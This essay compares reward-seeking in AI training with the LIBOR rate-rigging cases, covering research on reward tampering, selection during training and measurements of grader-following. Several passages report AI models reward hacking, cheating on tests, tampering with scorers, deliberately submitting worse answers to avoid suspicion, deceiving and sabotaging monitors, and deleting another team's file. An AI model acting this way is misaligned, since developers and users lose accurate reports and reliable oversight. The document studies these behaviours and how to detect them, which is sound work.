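Suppose the box usually reads 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it thinks the two explanations equally likely. If the reward depends on the camera, the sheet of paper adds 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total, so the expected gain is about 200. If the reward depends on the box, trying the paper wastes one step and loses 0.6. An agent that plans for reward will therefore try the paper. It will find that the paper works, because the camera does determine its reward, and its best plan will then be to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it.

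In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their paper with Osborne also discusses designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that care only about the near future or that imitate people, along with concerns about each.

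### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the starting assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that plan to get reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his view, training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, rather than giving the agent reward as a goal.

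He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the AI works, it is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the button strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. Later the AI may understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a desire to have its own parameters changed. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would make the AI stop caring about rubbish.

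Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it keeps the agents that get the most of it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their aim. Some learning algorithms have been proven to arrive at the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores far more widely than any real agent would. A person's brain, for example, does not force him to cross the world to try a drug just because it would be extremely rewarding.

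Much of the disagreement is about which agents training produces. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that training produces anything like it. Cohen and colleagues treat the test with the paper as low-risk, but it could be very risky for an agent that cares about rubbish, because the agent might lose its existing aims. They also expect any capable learner to consider the possibility that the reward itself is what matters. Turner asks why early training would strengthen thoughts about reward any more than thoughts about the colour of the wall.

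Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about exams, graders and cheating, so some of its early attempts may well include thoughts about how they will be scored. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. He also accepted that a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-related thinking, because it would help with tasks as different as mazes and sonnets. Others think he conceded too little. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

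### Which traits training spreads

Biologists have a formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, the Price equation, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to training. In its simplest form, where each attempt leaves copies in proportion to its score, the change in how common a trait is equals

Cov(r, z) / r̄.

Here *r* is an attempt's score, r̄ is the average score, and *z* is 1 if the attempt has the trait and 0 otherwise. The covariance Cov(r, z) is positive when attempts with the trait tend to score above average.

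Suppose three of eight attempts at a program pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0. Two of the three passed by overwriting the tests, and none of the failures tried that. The trait of overwriting tests therefore starts at 2/8, or 25 percent. Its covariance with the score is 2/8 − (3/8 × 2/8) = 0.156, and dividing by the average score of 0.375 gives a predicted increase of 0.417. After one round of copying, the trait would stand at about 67 percent, which is its share among the three passing attempts. A real training step makes only a small part of that change, and it can also alter the traits themselves, which the full equation covers with a second term.

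This calculation does not include what the model wanted, and it also applies to traits that do not contribute to the score. If the two attempts that overwrote the tests both began with a remark about the grader, the remark has the same covariance with the score as the overwriting, and selection favours both equally. Turner's argument and this one therefore rest on the same mechanism. Whether thoughts about the grader spread depends on how often they occur in early attempts and how well those attempts score.

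*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation inside a language model. The researchers trained the model on school-level mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features of its internal activity. They froze the layers where they measured those features, so any change in a feature's average level had to come from selection. Features that were associated with higher reward at the start tended to become more common, although the size and course of the change varied by feature.

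The mix of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An example shows why this could happen. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates over 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 chances to grow stronger, while a habit of working out what the grader wants could get all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets about 10 chances and the general one could still get 1,000. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even when it is very rare at the start.

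*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, makes this reasoning more formal. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or scheme, produced the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

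### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models respond to what they think will be rewarded. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users when the grader and users want the same thing, so the researchers made models believe that the two wanted different things.

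They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides, in which OpenAI's automated grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate what they had read. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks. The measure was

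R(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer *f*),

where R is the share of programs that use style *f*. If the shares were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers converted the shares to log-odds before averaging, so that styles which were already very common or very rare could be compared fairly with the rest.

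An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would agree, and adopted that style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please.

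The o3 snapshots sided increasingly with the grader as training went on across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent after reading documents that said it rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time. The late snapshot's rate before reading any documents was already close to 87 percent, so the larger change was the fall to 9 percent when the model believed honesty would be rewarded.

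This is much closer to a trader with a position than to the boat going in circles. Reward-related thinking had become strong enough in o3 to outweigh the wishes of OpenAI's leadership as described in the documents, which does not fit well with Turner's expectation that such thinking would stay secondary. This does not show that o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since the model was still doing tasks and nobody offered it reward for doing nothing.

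Evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was apparently helping it earn reward.

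The trend in o3 may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect, though this was a course project on one model.

### Asking models not to cheat

If a model cheated only because it had misunderstood what the user wanted, a clear request should stop it. METR tested this in June 2025 on a task to speed up a training script, and Rogero reproduces the results.

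| Added to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that Alzheimer's researchers would use the script | 70% |

These figures come from a single task, and some of the differences may be due to chance, but they make simple misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. The pattern could come from a habit left over from training or from the model expecting the grader to ignore the request.

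A larger study found that instructions can have a greater effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after being warned. The warning changed both the score a model could expect from cheating and the user's stated wishes, so the fall is at least as consistent with models responding to the score as with models obeying the user.

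### How an exploit becomes a habit

Selection makes some safeguards against human fraud less useful. An investigator who looks for a motive may find none, because a model can find an exploit by chance and training will strengthen it if it scores well. By the time a developer notices, later versions may use the exploit routinely. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash revealed the activity in July 2026. The company patched the system and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use it to communicate.

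Training may also strengthen more than the exploit itself. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests, it shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, reduces the spread to other bad behaviour.

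Rigging at UBS became routine in a partly similar way. The FSA found that at least 45 people took part or knew about it. Once submitters had agreed to a few requests, they treated the next one as ordinary business, and some people helped without an obvious stake of their own. The submitter who told a broker in July 2007 that the figure made no difference to him agreed to it anyway. A bank that pays and promotes its most profitable traders without checking how they made the money also selects for the methods they used.

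Traders could also plan ahead, and some models now appear to do so. UBS lowered its six-month submission gradually to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### The same incentive, different conduct

Incentives made rigging more likely but did not determine who would do it or how far they would go. Everyone with yen swaps had a stake in yen LIBOR, yet the three campaigns that the FSA described in detail were all Trader A's. The manager who supervised UBS's submitters accepted a shift of two basis points but refused a shift of seven.

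AI models differ at least as much. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, as *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported. Even models from one developer can differ widely. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0 and 18.6 percent.

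Gray Swan counts several kinds of conduct as cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. Faisal describes a run in which an agent, asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

Other tests show a narrower range. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity evaluations, and warned that the monitor probably missed some. The detected rates ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the results. AISI thought that cheating depended heavily on how developers had trained a model, not only on how capable it was. The difficulty of the task also matters.

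A low rate can also mean that a model recognised the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer. A model that behaves well for that reason would do well on a tracker and might still cheat in ordinary work.

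## Answers that can be shaded without being provably false

Many of the LIBOR submissions that traders influenced were only a basis point or two away from what the bank would otherwise have reported, and the submitter could often point to some market evidence for the altered figure. A contributor's discretion is the range of answers it could defend as honest. If that range is wide, the contributor can favour one side of a contract without giving an answer that an outsider could prove false.

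LIBOR's wording created such a range. Each bank had to estimate the rate at which it "could borrow funds", and even a bank that borrowed every day had no single figure to report. *USA v. Connolly* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit federal appeals court in New York, describes how James King chose most of Deutsche Bank's dollar submissions. King sometimes had to borrow $20 billion to $25 billion in a day, and large loans often cost more than small ones. If he could borrow $500 million at one rate and $1 billion at another, the definition did not specify which to submit; it mentioned a "reasonable market size", which the British Bankers' Association had deliberately left undefined. King also consulted a pricing spreadsheet and five brokers, whose figures could all differ.

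When nobwas lending, the range of possible answers came from uncertainty about the rate. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) contrasts this with a bank that holds firm offers between 2.50 and 2.53 percent. That bank will take the cheapest, so 2.50 is the only sensible submission. But submitters had usually not asked for offers. A submitter might be confident only that the rate would have been somewhere between 2.50 and 2.53, and submitting 2.50 would mean assuming the best possible outcome. EURIBOR submitters had even more room, because their rate was for lending between "prime banks", a term that was never defined.

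Averaging many estimates was meant to help LIBOR cope with this, and it works well when some banks err upwards and others downwards. Suppose the published rate is the mean of eight submissions, and each bank could honestly submit any rate within a range four basis points wide. If the banks pick points in their ranges at random, most of the errors cancel. But if all eight pick the top, the published rate is two basis points higher than if they had all picked the middle, even though every submission is defensible.

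### One or two basis points at a time

One Barclays submitter moved the bank's figures up or down by one or two basis points when its derivatives traders asked. The FSA found that he would otherwise have submitted different figures, and that the ones he did submit did not fit LIBOR's definition. But he thought Barclays could have raised money at those rates. Another submitter thought he could justify his figures with market data even on days when he might have taken a request into account.

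Messages sometimes recorded both the honest figure and the shaded one. On 13 March 2006, a Barclays submitter told a trader that he was entering 4.90 percent for three-month dollars although he should have been posting 4.91. Three days later, a submitter answered another request for a low three-month rate with 4.925. He said he would otherwise have submitted at least 4.93, but that it was hard to go below 4.925 given where cash was trading. Market rates limited how low he could go, but he could still shade his submission within that limit.

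The FSA also compared 111 requests from Barclays' dollar traders with the bank's submissions. It checked whether each submission, and Barclays' rank on the panel, had moved in the requested direction since the day before. About 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 percent were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. Some would have moved that way anyway, and the FSA gave no comparable figure for days without requests, so the traders' messages are better evidence than the percentages.

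UBS shaded its Swiss franc submissions even without a request. The FSA found that it routinely rounded all of them by between a quarter and half a basis point in whichever direction suited its trading position. Rounding is normally harmless because it goes up about as often as down. If each day's rounding had an even chance of helping the bank, it would help on 20 days in a row about once in a million tries. The full series was therefore very unlikely to be the result of honest rounding, even though no single figure would have looked odd.

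Fear of being caught seems to have limited the shading more than concern for accuracy did. The UBS manager accepted a shift of two basis points in yen LIBOR but refused to go "7bp away from the truth" for fear of a ban. Michael Curtler, King's manager at Deutsche Bank, testified that they typically moved a submission by half a basis point. When asked why they did not move it by ten, he said they had not wanted the change to be obvious.

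### Could the bank have borrowed at that rate?

The FSA read the definitions to mean that a submitter who considered a trader's position at all had acted improperly, however small the resulting change. It penalised Barclays for failing to observe proper standards of market conduct, so it did not have to show that Barclays could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

American prosecutors had a harder task because they charged two Deutsche Bank traders with fraud. One was Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders in New York. In November 2005 he asked for a high one-month dollar rate because his traders were due payments on about $15 billion. Curtler had expected to submit 4.29 percent and submitted 4.295 instead. The other seven submissions that counted that day were all 4.29, so the published rate rose to

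(7 × 4.29 + 4.295) / 8 = 4.290625 percent,

which appeared as 4.29063. On $15 billion for one month, that increase was worth about $7,800.

In 2018, a jury convicted Connolly and Gavin Black, a London trader. King, Curtler and a third colleague testified that they had known the practice was wrong, because the people on the other side of the trades did not know about it and lost money. The prosecution argued that Deutsche Bank's spreadsheet had produced one true rate each day, which the submitters then altered for the traders.

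The Second Circuit reversed the convictions in January 2022. It found that King and Curtler had adjusted the spreadsheet by hand even on days without requests, and that Deutsche Bank could borrow at several rates. In its view, a submission was not false if the bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at that rate, whatever the motive for choosing it. No witness had testified that Deutsche Bank submitted a rate at which it could not have borrowed.

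The court also found innocent explanations for the figures behind Connolly's convictions. On 13 August 2007, after he asked for a low rate, Deutsche Bank submitted 5.55 percent, five basis points below any other bank. But it had submitted the same figure on the previous business day, when there was no evidence of a request. On 15 August it submitted 5.53, although King had told Connolly that morning that the rate was looking like 5.57. Every bank on the panel submitted less that day than it had on the 13th. This general fall made the submission hard to prove false, though it does not explain why King's figure dropped by four basis points after he spoke to Connolly.

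Although the court reversed the convictions, it remarked that the traders' efforts "may have violated any reasonable notion of fairness", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Polk's *Second circuit reverses traders libor based wire fraud convictions*. The government had earlier used one of the theories from the trial to obtain $775 million in criminal penalties from Deutsche Bank for similar conduct, according to NYU's *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions*.

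The American test has a serious problem. A bank willing to overpay can almost always borrow at more than the market rate, so if "could" is taken literally, an inflated submission would almost never be false. The Second Circuit tried to avoid this by distinguishing rates that a bank would ask for and accept from inflated ones that would plainly harm it. The UK Supreme Court was unconvinced, and added that when nobody was lending, even a submission that was too low would be practically impossible to prove false.

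### Was it the submitter's real opinion?

Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives in Tokyo, first for UBS and then for Citigroup. In 2015 a London jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, and he received 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, who traded euro derivatives at Barclays, received four years in 2019. Both admitted trying to influence submissions. Hayes argued in his defence that cash might trade between 1.21 and 1.25 percent during a morning, and that he had only wanted submitters to choose the end of the range that suited him.

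The judge told Hayes's jury that a submission could not be a genuine assessment if the submitter had considered trading advantage at all, even if the figure would have been the same otherwise. Since Hayes admitted asking for figures that helped his trades, the jury had little left to decide except whether he had been dishonest.

In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that a submitter's wish to help a trader did not by itself prove that a LIBOR submission was false. A submission was a statement of opinion, so it was false if the submitter did not hold that opinion. A wish to help a trader might be a motive for lying, and a jury could treat it as evidence of a lie. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, found it hard to see what would be false about a submission of 2.53 percent if that was the submitter's best estimate, even if he had checked the bank's trading position before entering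 it. He also rejected a theory from the Court of Appeal that only the cheapest possible rate could be correct.

The court held that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either Hayes or Palombo, and it did not find that either had been honest. It also did not hold that submitters were free to help traders. Considering a bank's trading profit was a clear breach of EURIBOR's code of conduct, which bound the panel banks as a contract. Lord Leggatt thought it would also breach LIBOR's rules if they created legal obligations, but he left open whether they did.

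The table applies the three approaches to a bank that could have borrowed at any rate from 2.50 to 2.53 percent but no lower.

| What the submitter does to help a trader | FSA | Second Circuit | UK Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 2.51 but enters 2.53 | Improper | Not false | False |
| Thinks the whole range equally likely and enters 2.53 | Improper | Not false | A jury must decide whether the opinion was genuine |
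| Believes 2.53, checks the trader's position and enters 2.53 | Improper if the position was taken into account | Not false | Hard to call false, but still for a jury |
| Enters 2.40, knowing it is too low | Improper | False, if prosecutors can prove that nobody would have lent at 2.40 | False |

The disagreement mattered for other defendants. In August 2025 the Serious Fraud Office announced that several other rate-rigging convictions were potentially unsafe (Dalling and Kell, 2025, *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*). The office had prosecuted 20 people for rate-rigging between 2013 and 2019. Juries acquitted 11 and convicted seven, and two pleaded guilty. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five former Barclays employees and Christian Bittar (Associated Press and Harris-Davison). Bittar had pleaded guilty after the courts rejected his argument that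 the EURIBOR code allowed banks to consider their own interests.

Britain has had a specific offence of making false or misleading statements to set a benchmark since the Financial Services Act 2012. Prosecutors must prove that the statement was false or misleading, and that the person knew this or was reckless about it. The offence therefore doesn't settle how to treat someone who honestly believes a range of figures is defensible and submits the most profitable one.

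### Does it matter who picks the point in the range?

The traders had some good arguments. Deutsche Bank had no written policy on LIBOR and gave its submitters no training. Nikolaus Bömcke, the main author of the EURIBOR code, testified that banks were expected to consider their commercial interests. If two rates were equally appropriate, he said, it did not matter which one a bank picked. He and his colleagues had expected the subjective views of 64 banks to balance out. It also seems harsh to imprison someone for choosing one of two answers when nobody can show that the other was better.

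Lord Leggatt replied by imagining a teacher who honestly thinks an essay deserves between 75 and 80 marks. The student's parents have promised the teacher money for a high mark, so the teacher gives 80. Nobody would accept the excuse that 80 was within the range. The parents' money has nothing to do with the quality of the essay, just as a trader's position has nothing to do with the cost of borrowing.

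Bömcke's argument depends on the banks having opposing interests. Sometimes they did, and one UBS submitter complained to a manager that two of the bank's traders wanted conflicting submissions. But traders at different banks also coordinated their requests, and during the financial crisis most banks had the same reason to submit low rates, which was to look healthy. In those cases the average is biased however many banks contribute. The regulators' rule is therefore the best one for running a reference, even though breaking it is not enough to prove fraud. It is also practical because an administrator can forbid submitters from considering trading positions without knowing the correct rate.

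### Finding a bias when every answer is acceptable

An investigator can detect shading without knowing the right answer by checking whether the answers change with the interests of the person giving them. For a bank, the investigator can compare submissions from days when its traders wanted a high rate with those from days when they wanted a low one, after adjusting for market movements. If the submitter ignores the traders, the average difference should be close to zero.

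The 2026 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on snapshots of the o3 model used the same logic. Either Python style was acceptable, so no single program could have shown that the later snapshots leaned towards the grader's preference. Unlike LIBOR investigators, who could not rerun a morning with the trader's position reversed, the researchers could give copies of one model opposite beliefs.

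### Where AI scores leave room for judgement

A test that runs a program and compares its output with the correct one leaves the grader almost no discretion, much as a benchmark built from real trades leaves a submitter little to estimate. A rubric, which lists qualities to score, leaves more. If one of those qualities is clarity on a scale from 0 to 10, two careful graders could reasonably give the same answer a 7 and an 8. A grader who always gives 8 to confident-sounding answers and 7 to cautious ones may be able to defend every mark, but training on those marks will favour a confident tone.

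People who compare two answers face the same problem when the answers are about equally good. Suppose raters pick the more flattering answer in 55 percent of such cases. Developers commonly train a reward model so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores it gives the two answers. To match the raters, it must score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Any single rater's choice is easy to defend, but the reward model has turned a slight majority into a bonus that it can apply every time.

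When a model's answers are otherwise equally good, a small bias in the grader can determine which ones training reinforces. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and the grader gives 7.2 to the four that flatter the user and 7.0 to the rest. The average is 7.1, so training reinforces each flattering answer by 0.1 and discourages each of the others by the same amount. Some widely used algorithms also divide these differences by their standard deviation, which here is 0.1. The adjustments then become +1 and −1, and they would be just as large if the bonus for flattery were 0.02 instead of 0.2.

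Model judges may also show self-preference, scoring answers from the same model or a closely related one higher than their quality deserves. This is hard to measure because a strong model may write better answers. One method is to collect pairs of answers that human experts consider equally good, with one answer in each pair written by the judge's own model. The judge compares each pair twice, in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. If it picks its own model's answer 60 percent of the time, rather than 50, it has a bias of ten percentage points on close calls. Hiding which model wrote each answer does not necessarily help, since a judge can respond to a familiar style. Using a judge from another developer removes the most direct form of the problem, though the two models may have other preferences in common.

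The British test for fraud, whether a stated opinion was genuine, is little help with a model judge. It would not have exposed the OpenAI reward model that favoured answers that mentioned goblins, because nobody had told the model to lie and it had nothing to gain. Comparing its scores for similar answers with and without goblins would have revealed the bias.

Developers who report their own models' scores choose the prompt, the tools, the time limit and how much reasoning to allow, and there is often no standard choice. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60 percent on an evaluation with 200 tasks. Chance alone gives its measured score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the developer tries five equally good setups, and their results vary independently, the best will score about 64 percent on average. The developer can then publish that score with an accurate description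 of the setup.

That score is not false under the American test, because the model achieved it. Under the British test, the answer depends on whether the developer believes 64 percent is a fair estimate of what the model can do, which outsiders can rarely establish. The FSA's rule is easier to apply, since it depends only on whether an interest in the result influenced the choice of setup. A developer can show that no such interest did by publishing the setup before running the evaluation, or by letting someone with no stake in the score choose the setup.

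## When an attack pays: stake, weight and cost

Discretion gave LIBOR submitters room to shade their figures. It doesn't explain why traders pressed them harder on some days than on others, or why Barclays' traders approached other banks about EURIBOR far more often than about dollar LIBOR. A simple condition accounts for much of this. An attack on a record pays when

stake × weight × distortion > cost + expected penalty.

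The stake is the gain for each unit the record moves, as with the swap. The weight is how far the record moves when one contributor changes its input by one unit. The distortion is the gap between the contributor's input and the honest one. The expected penalty is the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

On Friday 10 March 2006, a dollar derivatives trader at Barclays told the bank's submitters that his desk had about $80 billion of contracts resetting on the Monday. According to the FSA, he wanted a very low three-month rate. One basis point on that amount over three months is worth

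$80 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $2 million.

That Monday, the submitter lowered his figure from 4.91 to 4.90 percent. Changing one submission by one basis point can move an average of eight by at most an eighth of a basis point, so the favour was worth at most $2 million × ⅛ × 1 = $250,000.

Rigging a submission cost close to nothing. One trader promised a submitter coffee, and a trader at another firm promised his contact at Barclays a bottle of Bollinger. Barclays had no formal checks for odd submissions until April 2010 and did not compare submissions with its actual borrowing until May 2010. If the bank had expected a fine of $50 million for getting caught, a gain of $250,000 would have been worth the risk as long as the chance of getting caught was below half a percent. A trader could hope for a bigger bonus and a submitter for a small favor, but the bank would pay the fine.

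### Getting "kicked out" of the average

The trader with the $80 billion added that he would prefer Barclays' submission to get "kicked out", meaning so low that the calculation ignored it. The way the calculation trims submissions explains why he would want this.

Suppose sixteen banks submit 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 and so on up to 5.16 percent. Trimming the four lowest and four highest leaves 5.05 to 5.12, which average 5.085. If the bank at 5.12 submits 5.00 instead, its figure is trimmed as one of the four lowest, and 5.04, which was previously trimmed, now counts. The eight remaining figures run from 5.04 to 5.11 and average 5.075. Although its own figure was excluded, the bank has lowered the rate by one basis point, worth $2 million to a desk with $80 billion resetting.

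Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, write that a single bank can move the published rate despite trimming, and that the belief that it can't is a common misconception. In their example from the Australian dollar panel, which had only seven banks, the bank with the lowest submission on 29 June 2012 could have raised the published rate by 0.8 basis points by matching the highest one.

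In the sixteen-bank example, a submission of 5.00 would have lowered the rate no more than 5.04 and would have been easier to notice. A trader who could predict the other submissions would stop at 5.04, but one who couldn't might ask for something lower to be safe. A bank whose honest figure is 5.08 can lower the rate by only half a basis point, and a bank whose honest figure is 5.04 or below can't lower it at all.

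If the banks at 5.11 and 5.12 both drop to 5.00, the average falls to 5.065. Two desks with $80 billion each would then gain $4 million each instead of $2 million, and neither would have to misreport its rate by more than it would have alone. Five banks acting together could push the rate down as far as they liked, because the calculation drops only the four lowest figures.

An alternative is the median, which with sixteen banks is the average of the eighth and ninth submissions. In this example it does no better than the trimmed average, because the submissions are evenly spaced. It falls from 5.085 to 5.075 when the bank at 5.12 drops out of the top half. If the four middle banks had all submitted 5.085, the same attack would still have moved the trimmed average by one basis point but would not have moved the median. It would also take eight banks to push the median as low as they liked,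 compared with five for the trimmed average.

Eisl and colleagues used real three-month submissions from January 2005 to June 2012 to check how much this matters. They held the other banks' figures fixed and calculated how far one, two or three banks could have moved the rate.

| Reference | Panel size, June 2012 | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
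| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 basis points | 1.50 basis points |
| EURIBOR | 43 | 0.17 basis points | 0.54 basis points |

Switching to the median reduced these effects by about a third. Picking one submission at random left the average effect about the same and made the outcome more volatile. For the Barclays desk, 0.45 basis points would have been worth $900,000. Deutsche Bank had far more at stake. Eisl and colleagues cite its calculation that in September 2008 it stood to make or lose €68 million for each basis point. These figures describe what banks could have done, and the submissions alone don't show who did it.

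### When Barclays' traders asked

If the condition is right, traders should have tried hardest to move a benchmark on the days when the most money depended on it. Most interest-rate futures used the rates published on four Mondays a year, and some used a Monday in another month. Many of the Barclays episodes that the FSA described in detail fall on those Mondays: 13 March, 16 October, 13 November and 18 December 2006, and 19 February and 19 March 2007. For the December date, a trader asked four days ahead for a low three-month rate, and a submitter put a reminder in his calendar. Barclays' submission fell by half a basis point that Monday and went back up the next day.

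The FSA chose its examples, though, so they are not a proper test of clustering. Swaps also reset on ordinary days, and a request took only one email, so even a modest reset was reason enough to send one. The dollar traders sent requests on 16 of the 20 submission days in February 2006.

The FSA counted at least 173 requests to Barclays' submitters about dollar LIBOR, 58 about EURIBOR and 26 about yen LIBOR. Barclays' submissions matched 86 percent of the 42 EURIBOR requests that the FSA checked, compared with about 70 percent of the dollar requests. These percentages suggest how often submitters went along with a request, but they don't show whether the published rate moved.

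Requests to other banks fit the condition better. Barclays' traders made at least 63 such requests between February 2006 and October 2007, 56 of them about EURIBOR. The EURIBOR panel had more than 40 banks, so one bank had very little weight. Eisl and colleagues estimate that three banks working together could move EURIBOR slightly further than one bank could move dollar LIBOR, so traders who wanted a useful shift in EURIBOR needed help from other banks.

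The most elaborate attempt targeted three-month EURIBOR on 19 March 2007. From the previous December, a euro trader at Barclays planned to build up futures that would pay more if the rate was low that day. He talked to traders at several other panel banks and swore one of them to secrecy. On the day, he asked that trader to have his bank put its submission "in the basement". When he learned that a Barclays colleague was bidding for three-month money, which could have pushed rates up, he contacted the colleague, who then stopped bidding. Afterwards the Barclays trader boasted that he had prepared for two months and said the trick was not to do it alone.

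### Looking for manipulation in the submissions

Investigators had emails, but economists outside the banks had only the published figures. In *LIBOR Manipulation?*, Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues used a screen designed to find cartels to follow up 2008 newspaper allegations that banks were reporting unjustifiably low borrowing costs. Competitors' prices normally move when their costs do, so prices that hardly move can be a sign of collusion. The screen found suspicious patterns. But in a market with few loans, submitters might also repeat yesterday's figure because they had nothing better to use, and about 41 percent of three-month dollar submissions from 2005 to early 2011 were the same as the day before.

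That figure comes from Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, which includes a more specific test that Youle developed with Connan Snider. They assumed that a bank chooses its submission *q* to maximise

v × L − (δ/2)(q − c)².

Here *L* is the published rate, *v* is the bank's stake in it, *c* is the bank's true borrowing cost, and δ sets how fast the risk of getting caught grows as the submission moves away from the truth. The best choice is

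q = c + (v/8δ) × G,

where *G* is the probability that the submission will count in the average. The 8 is there because eight submissions count, so each has a weight of one eighth. A bank that wants a low rate has a negative *v*, so it goes below its true cost. Once it reaches the fourth-lowest submission, *G* falls to zero and it has no reason to go further. Submissions should therefore pile up at that point, and there should be too few just below it.

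To judge how many submissions would be "too few", Snider and Youle predicted each bank's submissions from the panel's earlier figures. Their statistical model let similar banks move together over the long run, but it did not let a bank follow whichever other bank was fourth lowest that day. It predicted that 10.5 percent of submissions would fall within one basis point below the fourth-lowest submission from the other fifteen banks. The actual share was 7.1 percent. The gap was wider between January 2005 and July 2007, when the predicted share was 14.1 percent and the actual share was 6.7 percent. By 2010 the gap had almost disappeared for the one-basis-point range, though it remained for ranges of other widths.

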